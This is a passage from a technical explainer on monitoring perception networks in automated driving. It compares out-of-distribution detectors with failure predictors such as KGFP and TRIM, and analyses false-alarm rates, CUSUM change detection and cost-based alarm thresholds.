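The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each collection, the team prepared nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three with deliberate attacks. The team ran two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, on all 27 sets, for a total of 54 tests.

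In the tests with new classes, the median monitor recall was below 0.93, so the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks. Many of the alarms on those images were also false, because the network had labelled the images correctly.

The recall follows from three numbers: the share *u* of unfamiliar inputs in the test, the error rate e_u on unfamiliar inputs, and the error rate e_f on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches all errors on unfamiliar inputs and none on familiar ones, so

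monitor recall = u·e_u / (u·e_u + (1 − u)·e_f)

One of the networks misread 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If half of the test images show new classes, on which every output is wrong, a perfect detector of new classes has a recall for errors of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.063), or 94%. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, the recall drops to 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

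The 2022 experiment used classifiers on tiny images, so the 0.93 figure doesn't carry over to a pedestrian detector. The formula still applies, and it suggests that benchmarks with many unfamiliar images overstate how well OOD detectors would work in a car, which would encounter far fewer such images on its usual roads.

OOD tests can also lead engineers to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in the same 54 tests, once by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and once by how well they caught errors. The box monitor by Henzinger's group clearly had the highest recall for errors, but the OOD results didn't show this.

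### No natural line between familiar and unfamiliar

The set D_ID has no clear border, so there is no definite point at which a gradually altered image stops being familiar. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening CIFAR-10 images in steps. Their network labelled 93.7% of the unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

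The choice of that point matters a great deal. Suppose a test has equally many images at each of the four levels, and a perfect OOD detector flags every image on the unfamiliar side of the line. The four accuracies then give the rates below.

| Images count as unfamiliar from | Monitor recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 95% | 65% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 80% | 35% |
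| Brightness factor 4 | 47% | 14% |

Each of the three detectors classifies every input correctly by its own definition, yet one misses 5% of the errors and another more than half. Fog, dusk and rain also change gradually, so a carmaker would have to choose a cutoff too.

Asking people to decide which inputs are unfamiliar doesn't solve the problem. For one collection of photographs, two annotators judged each image independently, and the researchers kept only images that both considered unfamiliar. But the network may easily handle an image that looks odd to a person, and this method leaves out all the doubtful cases.

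Guérin and colleagues mention a clearer definition: a set of images is out of distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But this definition depends on the network and applies only to sets of images, so a monitor can't use it to accept or reject a single frame.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs call for different rules

Even with a clear border, the best rule for catching errors would differ from the best rule for catching unfamiliar inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the two. To catch errors at the lowest cost, a monitor should accept an input *x* when

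highest P(class | x) ≥ 1 − c

where P is the true probability of each class given the input, and *c* is the cost of rejecting an input relative to the cost of an error. To catch unfamiliar inputs, it should accept *x* when

p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

where *p* is how common the input is in each source and π is the share of familiar inputs. The first rule concerns which class the input belongs to, and the second concerns where the input came from.

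An unfamiliar input can be easier to classify than a familiar one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network distinguishes cars from trucks, which are equally common, by a single number. Cars have values around −1 and trucks around +1, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most common value overall is then 0, where the two curves cross and even the best possible network is wrong half the time. A value of 4 is about a hundred times rarer, but a vehicle with that value has a 99.97% probability of being a truck. A monitor that looks for rare values would therefore reject the vehicle at 4 and accept one at 0.

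Zhu and colleagues found the same conflict in practice when they measured how well different scores separated wrong outputs from right ones on familiar images. On a CIFAR-100 network, plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the energy score reached only 0.77, even though it had recognised unfamiliar pictures better in the tests described earlier. They saw similar losses with other network designs and on ImageNet. A carmaker that replaces confidence with the energy score may therefore detect more unfamiliar inputs but miss more errors on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise summarises recent studies as showing that techniques tuned for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting failures.

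Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) show where each kind of score works in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which tests a dozen scores on six image collections. The tests cover familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. They measure the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

In one of these tests, which used new varieties of known classes, such as new breeds of a known animal, a network's average error rate was 10.5% when confidence was used as the score and 15.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. When the same type of network read house numbers and was also shown CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 4.9% compared with 5.3%. OOD scores beat confidence mainly when the new classes were very different from the known ones.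 Across the whole range, none of the published methods tested did better than simple confidence.

### Why a wrong input can look familiar

An anomaly score computed from a network's activations can use only the features the network has learned to extract. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced largely the same activations. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

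To find out how much of this problem a better score could solve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor never has this advantage, but the classifier still couldn't fully separate the two groups. Its performance improves slowly with network size, and even with the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC on a hard test was more than 0.05 below perfect.

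Deliberate attacks exploit a network's sensitivity to certain changes in its input, and these changes are often too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial.

Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. If a neuron multiplies every value by a parameter of size 0.01, and the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its parameter, the neuron's sum shifts by about 15. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the sum by about 0.04. Real networks have many layers, but an attacker can use the same principle to find tiny changes that have a large effect on the output.

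An input monitor that averages the differences over all pixels measures a mean squared change of only 0.0001 in either case. A monitor of the activations is more likely to detect the attack, because the attack must change some activations to change the output. But the changed activations may be typical of another class, in which case they do not look unusual even though the output is wrong. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also choose changes that keep the anomaly score low.

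The perfect-detector experiment doesn't measure this danger, because the simulated detector flags every attacked image by definition. Real monitors miss some attacked images. For example, the monitor on PolyYOLO flagged fewer than two thirds of the weakly attacked street scenes.

### A monitor trained on missed people

If errors are the target, engineers can train a monitor on examples of errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for people missed by YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector. Their monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, one of the vision foundation models described earlier. It works as follows:

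1. The researchers run YOLOv8 on labelled photographs and mark an image "unsafe" if it missed at least one person, and "safe" otherwise.
2. One small network condenses YOLOv8's features, taken at three scales for small, medium and large objects, to a list *a* of 64 numbers. It can draw on DINO's features in doing so. Another network condenses DINO's features to a list *b* of 64 numbers.
3. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists, s = (a·b) / (‖a‖·‖b‖). The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
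4. Training adjusts the small networks so that the cosine is high for safe images and low for unsafe ones. YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged.
5. On a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the cosine is below 0.843. The researchers chose this threshold so that 5% of safe validation images caused a false alarm.

Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. An image that neither network can interpret should therefore give a low cosine and set off an alarm, even if the training data included nothing like it.

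Zimmermann and colleagues compared KGFP with three OOD detectors that also use YOLOv8's features. KNN measures the distance to similar training images, while GRAM and ViM check whether the features vary in the usual combinations. The table shows YOLOv8's person recall (the share of people it found) on the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six visual shifts |
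|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On everyday photographs, the OOD detectors were little better than guessing at telling unsafe images from safe ones. Their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55, while KGFP reached 0.93. YOLOv8 presumably missed people because they were small, hidden or in odd poses, none of which makes an image unfamiliar.

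The comparison is uneven because only KGFP learned from labelled failures. But the labels don't account for its whole lead, since a monitor trained on the same labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. The angle itself matters little, as replacing it with an ordinary small network lowered person recall by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to come from combining the labels with both sets of features.

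#### Strong visual shift

The six visual shifts are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather. On average, KGFP's lead over KNN shrank from 19 percentage points to 1.4. ViM did better than KGFP on sketches, and KNN did better on handmade figures. The study's conclusion gives 85% person recall for new visual domains too, but that contradicts its results.

Zimmermann and colleagues explain that in such extreme styles, unfamiliarity and failure go together. YOLOv8 found only a quarter of the people in sketches, so a detector that flags whatever looks least like a photograph will usually be right. KGFP, by contrast, had learned from failures in photographs.

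The fixed threshold probably also contributes. Averaged over the six shifts, KGFP still ranked images by risk better than KNN, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.69. But the threshold was chosen on photographs and may have accepted too many risky images. Engineers couldn't easily correct the threshold on the road, because nobody labels the new images there.

Of the six shifts, only bad weather matters much for driving. On that shift, the lead over KNN was 3 points, and YOLOv8 still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images.

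#### The share of rejected images

Person recall among accepted images can rise because the monitor rejects difficult scenes. Suppose a detector finds 64 of the 100 people in a set of images. The monitor rejects the crowded images, in which the detector found 30 of 60 people. In the accepted images, the detector found 34 of 40 people, so person recall rises from 64% to 85%. But the car can now use only 34 of the 64 detections, and it needs another way to deal with the rejected scenes.

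Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of images KGFP rejected. The 5% false-alarm rate limits only how many safe images are rejected. An image with ten people is unsafe if YOLOv8 misses one of them, so a busy street could set off alarms almost continuously. Without the rejected share, the 84.5% isn't enough to work out how often a car could keep driving normally.

The photographs are also not road scenes. TRIM, which also learned from labelled missed objects, was tested on road data and outperformed a distance-based anomaly score by a much smaller margin. KGFP must run DINO alongside the detector, and its developers have not yet measured the delay this causes.

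Zhu and colleagues point out that a very accurate network makes few errors on its training data, so a failure predictor has few examples to learn from. Engineers can collect errors on fresh labelled data instead, but the more accurate the detector, the more data they must label to find each error. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, three methods that learn a confidence score during training also performed poorly on corrupted images and new varieties of known classes.

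### When can a monitor learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Learning theory adds a more basic limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study an algorithm that receives *n* labelled examples from a familiar source and none from an unfamiliar one. It must then flag unfamiliar inputs in a mixture of the two sources and classify the familiar ones, without knowing the proportions. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm *A* satisfies

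E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

for every pair of sources under consideration. *R* is the risk, meaning the average cost of mistakes, and *S* is the set of examples. The term inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any rule *h* of the permitted type can approach. Put simply, with enough familiar examples the algorithm should do almost as well as the best rule available, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

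No algorithm can achieve this if any pair of sources is possible, because the two sources can overlap. Suppose an image of a white van in fog could come from either source. It is best to accept the image if unfamiliar inputs are rare and to flag it if they are common. The training examples don't show how common unfamiliar inputs will be, so no amount of familiar data can settle the choice.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the permitted rules, OOD detection remains unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar sources never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the algorithm can't determine whether a gap belongs to the familiar source or to an unfamiliar one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUROC.

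Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under stronger assumptions. For example, a large enough network can learn OOD detection if the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but there are 256^150,528 possible images with 150,528 values of 256 levels each, so the guarantee has little practical use. Their result for "far" OOD detection, in which a minimum distance separates familiar and unfamiliar inputs, is more useful. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in all situations.

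Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic because they also consider a weaker goal. The strict definition requires a fixed number of examples to suffice for every permitted pair of sources, whereas the weaker one lets the number depend on the pair, as long as the algorithm eventually succeeds.

| Assumption | Weaker goal | Strict goal |
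|---|---|---|
| The sources don't overlap | not always possible | not always possible |
| At least a distance τ separates them | possible | possible if the familiar inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one source varies smoothly | possible | possible if the familiar inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | not possible in two or more dimensions | not possible in two or more dimensions |
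| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | possible | not possible |

For sources at least τ apart, their method amounts to accepting every input within τ of a training example and flagging the rest. This is a distance-based monitor, and the theory shows that it relies on unfamiliar inputs never coming closer than τ to a training example. A sofa on a clear motorway might meet that condition in a suitable feature space, but gradually thickening fog doesn't, because it changes continuously from familiar to unfamiliar.

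Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. But even where OOD detection is learnable, the theorems guarantee at most a perfect detector like the one Guérin and colleagues simulated. That detector still accepts every wrong output on a familiar input.

### What OOD detection is still good for

The best argument for OOD detection is that it needs no examples of failure. Engineers can build an OOD monitor from the training data alone, before anyone knows how the network will fail, whereas a failure predictor has to learn from failures already found and labelled. Adding an "anything else" class to the network has a similar problem, because it works only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where this is unrealistic, since the surprises differ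 each time.

OOD scores also give some information about ordinary errors. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), all the OOD detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests had much more trouble telling unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones than from correctly classified ones. Some alarms that an OOD test counts as false would therefore catch a real error. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' results, where the energy score did worse than confidence but far better than chance. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proposes combining two scores, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely misclassifications.

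An OOD detector can also warn before the first error. In the simulated braking test, the rain left the training range before the distance error became large, so a monitor that reacted only to large errors would have warned later. Guérin and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unfamiliar inputs over consecutive data to detect a drop in performance. If a monitor normally flags 1% of frames and the share climbs to 30% within a few minutes, the car has probably entered conditions that its developers tested little or not at all, even if every output so far has been right.

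Using the monitor for early warning requires a different measure of success. An early warning counts as a false alarm when each frame is scored separately, because the output was still correct at that point. The warning's value depends on whether errors follow, and in light drizzle they may not.

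## How many false alarms does it take to catch the faults?

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more wrong outputs but also causes more false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate of TRIM, the lidar monitor from the first section, over a wide range of recalls, and their results show how high it can get.

### What TRIM reads

CenterPoint, the detector that TRIM monitors, processes each lidar frame as a stack of maps seen from above. Each map, or channel, responds to a different pattern. TRIM can read the channels' activations at three points: an early block with 128 channels, a middle block with 256, and a later stage, the neck, with another 256. For each channel, it keeps the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. That makes 5 × 640 = 3,200 numbers per frame. The best version leaves out the neck and uses 1,920.

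Each failure score uses four frames, which span 1.5 seconds at nuScenes' two labelled frames per second. The team trained the small network that computes the score on 22,507 frames, and CenterPoint had missed something in 3,040 of them. The network runs in 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect and summarise the activations.

A missed road user counts only if it is within a corridor extending 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. CenterPoint missed at least one road user in this corridor in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The label is the same for a missed pedestrian just in front of the bumper and a missed parked car 50 m away.

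Using four frames instead of one raised the best version's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. A version with all three reading points predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones (0.687 compared with 0.692). It may not be anticipating new misses, since an object that CenterPoint misses now may still be missing from its list 1.5 seconds later.

### The price of each extra fault

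The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold. The counts are calculated from the rates reported for the best version, and the last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Monitor recall | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | False alarms per extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 7.8 |
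| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 13 |

Catching the first half of the faults produces fewer than three false alarms per fault. Catching the last 46 in the table produces 13 per fault, because their scores are similar to those of ordinary correct frames. At 99% recall, every version of the monitor raised an alarm on at least 92% of the correct frames.

At 95% recall, TRIM raises 4,744 alarms, of which 872 (18%) are correct. This is hardly better than the 15% that a monitor would achieve by flagging every frame. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 46 of the 1,275 frames TRIM accepts (3.6%) are wrong. But the car could use CenterPoint's output without an alarm in only about one frame in five.

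How often an alarm is right depends on the base rate *b*, the share of frames that are wrong, as well as on the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

share of alarms that are right = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose better training cut the base rate from 15% to 1%, while the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at 95% and 75.9%. Only 1.2% of the monitor's alarms would be right. To make half of them right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1%. A more accurate detector therefore needs a monitor with a much lower false-alarm rate if people are to take the alarms seriously.

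### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but a car can use only a small part of that range. If a carmaker accepts false alarms on at most 1% of correct frames, the usable part contributes no more than 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that catches every fault at that setting could therefore have an AUROC of 1, while one that catches none could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

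The AUROC can also be misleading at high recall. With all three reading points, extending TRIM from one frame to four raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed at 83%. Extending it to eight frames raised the AUROC only slightly more, to 0.697, but cut the false-alarm rate to 77%.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether a particular threshold will work. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version three times with different random starting points. The standard deviation was only 0.003 for the AUROC, but ten percentage points for recall at a threshold of 0.5. Engineers who retrain such a monitor therefore can't simply keep the old threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the usual measures for largely ignoring the threshold, and proposes one that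 penalises monitors whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie close together.

### Why low confidence was worse than guessing

For comparison, Yatbaz and colleagues tried a monitor that raises an alarm when CenterPoint's highest confidence score in a frame is low. Its AUROC was 0.436, below chance, because CenterPoint was typically more confident in frames where it had missed something.

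The likely reason is that these frames contain more objects, which raises both the maximum confidence and the risk of a miss. Suppose a detector misses each object with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. It misses at least one object in 4% of frames with two objects, and in 33% of frames with twenty. A frame with twenty objects is also more likely to include one that is close and fully visible, which gives a high maximum confidence.

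Reversing the rule so that high confidence triggers the alarm would give an AUROC of 0.564, but the monitor would mostly be detecting busy streets.

### From frames to hours

Ten frames per second is 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means up to 360 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one an hour requires a rate below 0.003%. At 95% recall, TRIM raised 3,872 false alarms in 50 minutes of driving, more than one a second.

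Successive alarms often concern the same situation, so the number of false alarms also depends on how one counts them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes a system that predicts when a driver will take over from the automation. At one setting, the system detected 57% of the takeovers. It raised false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of them, because a single flagged interval flags the whole window. According to the study, neither false-alarm percentage is a rate per hour of driving.

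Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count events per minute. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, checks networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. It predicts whether the path will bring the car within 1 m of another road user in the next three seconds. On recorded drives, such a conflict means the planned path would have brought the car too close to where the other road user actually went, not that the car hit anyone.

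The researchers merge consecutive alarms into one event and count it as false if no conflict occurs during it or in the following three seconds. The better version of RiskMonitor had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on four planning networks, far above what TRIM achieved on its own task. Yet it caught only 34% to 54% of the conflicts at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds.

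A carmaker would want results at one false alarm per hour or fewer, but the test drives total only 50 minutes. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT = 3. A monitor with no false alarms in 50 minutes could therefore still have a true rate of 3.6 per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour takes three hours without a false alarm, and showing it is below one per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours.

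*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting handovers between driver and automation, reports results at one false alarm per driving hour. Across three versions of the task, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of the handovers. Predicting a person's decision differs from detecting a network's error, but few studies of monitors yet report recall at such a limit.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

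A simple way to reduce false alarms is to ignore brief alarms. Suppose the car reacts only when three successive frames exceed the threshold. If each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm and frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten frames per second, that gives about 0.04 false alarms an hour instead of 360.

In practice, however, false alarms come in bursts. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 flagged frames per hour then form about 36 bursts, averaging ten frames each. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the car reacts falsely about 29 times an hour, roughly 800 times as often as it would if false alarms were independent.

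The rule also makes the monitor miss more faults. If the monitor flags each faulty frame with a probability of 80%, again independently, the chance that it flags all three frames of a three-frame fault is 0.8³, or 51%. Without the rule, a single alarm would be enough, and the chance of that is over 99%. A fault that lasts only two frames can never trigger a reaction, while one that lasts ten frames has a 96% chance of producing three alarms in a row. If detections are instead fully dependent, so that the monitor recognises a given fault either in every frame or in none, the rule delays the reaction to faults of at least three frames but does not cause any of them to be missed.

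How much the lost detections matter depends on how long a fault must last to be dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The software keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A three-frame rule would leave some time to react here. An earlier simulation study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), likewise found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency did.

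This rule does not suit some monitors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested plausibility checks on objects whose reported position was wrong. In one scenario, the checks caught over 95% of brief errors larger than 0.4 m, but they did worse as errors persisted over several frames. A check for sudden jumps responds when the error begins and may then stop raising alarms, so a rule that waits for three alarms would discard the best evidence of the error.

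An alternative is to use two thresholds. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) monitors driving for violations of social rules, such as failing to make way for an ambulance. Its alarm starts when the safety score falls below one threshold and ends only when the score rises above a second, higher one. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, this reduced the share of falsely flagged frames from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten frames per second, that still leaves about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour. The drive contained no violations, so it doesn't show how many real alarms the filter would miss or delay.

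### Detecting the moment of change

A count of three treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. Change-point detection also uses the size of the scores. It assumes that they follow one distribution, *f*, until an unknown moment, and another, *g*, from then on. The standard method is CUSUM, the running sum that also appeared in the simulated braking test. In its classic form, it is

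S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + ln[g(score) / f(score)])

If a score is twice as common after the change as before, it adds 0.69 to the sum *S*, and if it is half as common, it subtracts 0.69. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *b*.

Researchers judge such a monitor by two numbers. The mean time to false alarm is the average time until S reaches *b* when nothing has changed. The worst-case delay is the average time from the change to the alarm, assuming the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable scores.

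Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the theorem that connects the two. If *b* is the natural logarithm of the desired mean time to false alarm, counted in steps, the monitor meets that target, and for large *b*

worst-case delay ≈ b / D

where *D* is the average amount that each new score adds to the sum after the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *g* and *f*.

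At ten steps per second, allowing one false alarm per hour gives *b* = ln 36,000 ≈ 10.5, and the delay is about one second if *D* = 1. Allowing only one per 100 hours raises *b* to 15.1 and the delay to 1.5 seconds, so an extra half-second makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. But if the fault changes the scores only slightly and *D* = 0.1, the two delays are about 10 and 15 seconds, which is far too slow to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

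The theorem assumes independent scores and known distributions. In Guo and colleagues' tests on recorded traffic, CUSUM needed 3 steps to detect a change when given both distributions and 8 when given only their means and variances. Two simpler statistical tests with the same mean time to false alarm needed 15 and 50.

#### When normal errors vary

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the method to traffic in which the size of ordinary errors varies. They monitor networks that predict where nearby vehicles will drive. The monitor can use the actual prediction error as its score, because the vehicles' true paths become known once they have moved. However, an error averaged over the whole predicted path is known only after the predicted period has passed, and the reported delays don't appear to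 include this wait.

On three public datasets, the errors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group contained 6% to 42% of them, depending on the network and dataset. Errors in motorway traffic mostly stayed in the low group, while those in city traffic often switched between the two. A CUSUM with only one normal distribution can flag an ordinary large error at a junction as a change, and one threshold can't suit both kinds of traffic.

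The Mode-Aware version of CUSUM assigns each error to the more probable group and compares it with what is normal for that group. It keeps a separate running sum for each group and adjusts each threshold to the spread of recent errors. The table compares the two versions in simulated sequences, with all figures in steps. The times to false alarm are rounded and converted from logarithms.

| How the groups alternate | Delay, one distribution | Delay, mode-aware | Time to false alarm, one distribution | Time to false alarm, mode-aware |
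|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| At random at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Depending on the previous step | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| In an arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

Mode-Aware CUSUM helps most when a group tends to persist for a while, which is also the most realistic case. There it cuts the delay by 40% and nearly doubles the time to a false alarm, to 2,200 steps. But at ten steps per second, that is less than four minutes, so the monitor would still raise about 16 false alarms an hour.

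The changes were also artificial. Guo and Su altered recorded paths from a known moment onwards, using an attack that keeps the motion physically possible. In most tests they gave the monitor the distribution of the resulting errors, which a carmaker wouldn't know in advance. In a separate comparison, the detection delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor had the full distribution, 9.1 when it had only the mean and variance, and 12.4 when it had none of this information. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 3.5%, because it depends mainly on what is normal before the change.

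#### A comparison with a fixed budget

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) compared several decision rules on a small off-road robot. Their network scores the risk that a human observer will soon judge it unsafe for the robot to continue. Every rule used the same scores and was allowed up to ten false alarms per hour. CUSUM caught 85 of 142 hazards, while a threshold on single frames caught 53.

Adding up evidence doesn't always help, though. A plain sum over the last few frames caught only 26 hazards, and a martingale similar to the one in the braking test caught 16. Kang and Seo attribute CUSUM's advantage to how it treats normal driving. In their version, a score adds to the sum only if it is more than three robust standard deviations above the normal level, and lower scores reduce it. About 97% of normal frames therefore push the sum back towards zero.

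The actual false-alarm rates at the five test sites ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 per hour for CUSUM and from 0 to 17.8 for the single-frame threshold. The researchers set each threshold from the first two minutes of normal driving at a site. One alarm in two minutes is already 30 an hour, so the threshold had to lie above every value in that recording, which was too short to show how often rarer peaks occur.

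### The break-even probability

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm false alarms and missed faults do, so none of these methods determines that number. Let *p* be the probability that the current output is wrong, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_false be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a missed fault.

Raising an alarm costs (1 − p)·C_false on average, because it does harm only if the output was correct. Accepting the output costs p·C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

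(1 − p)·C_false < p·C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds 50%. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

This version assumes that a justified alarm prevents all the harm. If a caught fault still causes harm C_caught, for example because the car brakes too late to avoid hitting something, C_miss − C_caught replaces C_miss. The break-even probability then rises because the alarm prevents less harm.

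The rule also needs the probability of a fault, and TRIM's score isn't one, although it lies between 0 and 1. The researchers balanced the training data so that wrong frames were about as common as correct ones, but only 15% of test frames are wrong, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability nearer 15% than 50%. Engineers can correct this by grouping labelled frames by score and calculating the fraction that are wrong in each group. A conformal p-value doesn't fit the rule either, because it measures how rare a score is among normal inputs, not how likely a fault is.

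Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing TRIM's threshold by how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. As the last column of the first table shows, going from 90% to 95% recall adds 13 false alarms for each extra fault caught, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed fault is more than about 27 times as bad, flagging all the frames that TRIM accepts at 95% recall would be better than accepting them, since one in 28 is wrong.

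Most of the 918 wrong frames would not have led to a collision, so the average missed fault in this dataset does far less harm than a crash. A fatal collision is more than 27 times as bad as a moment of needless slowing, so if every missed fault were counted as a fatal collision, the rule would require the monitor to raise an alarm on almost every frame.

### Why neither cost is constant

How much harm a missed fault does depends on where the object is, how fast the car is going and how soon the detector picks up the object again. Suppose a detector fails to detect a pedestrian 70 m ahead for half a second, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car travels 4 m in that time and then needs 6 m to stop, so the error does no harm. At 100 km/h, it travels 14 m and then needs 64 m to stop, which is 8 m more than the remaining distance.

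The harm from a false alarm depends on the car's response and the traffic around it. Slowing down on an empty street delays the car by a few seconds, whereas sudden braking in front of a lorry may cause a rear-end collision. With invented harm scores of 1,000 for a missed fault and 1 for a false alarm on the empty street, the break-even probability of a fault is 0.1%. If a false alarm on the motorway scores 50, the break-even probability rises to 4.8%. Each response also needs its own threshold, because easing off the accelerator unnecessarily does less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop.

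The same limit on false alarms can have different effects in different driving situations. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a driving monitor and rates it by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Tightening the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowered the F1 score at unprotected intersections from 71.5% to 61.5%, but raised it slightly, from 34.4% to 35.7%, when a neighbouring car cut in.

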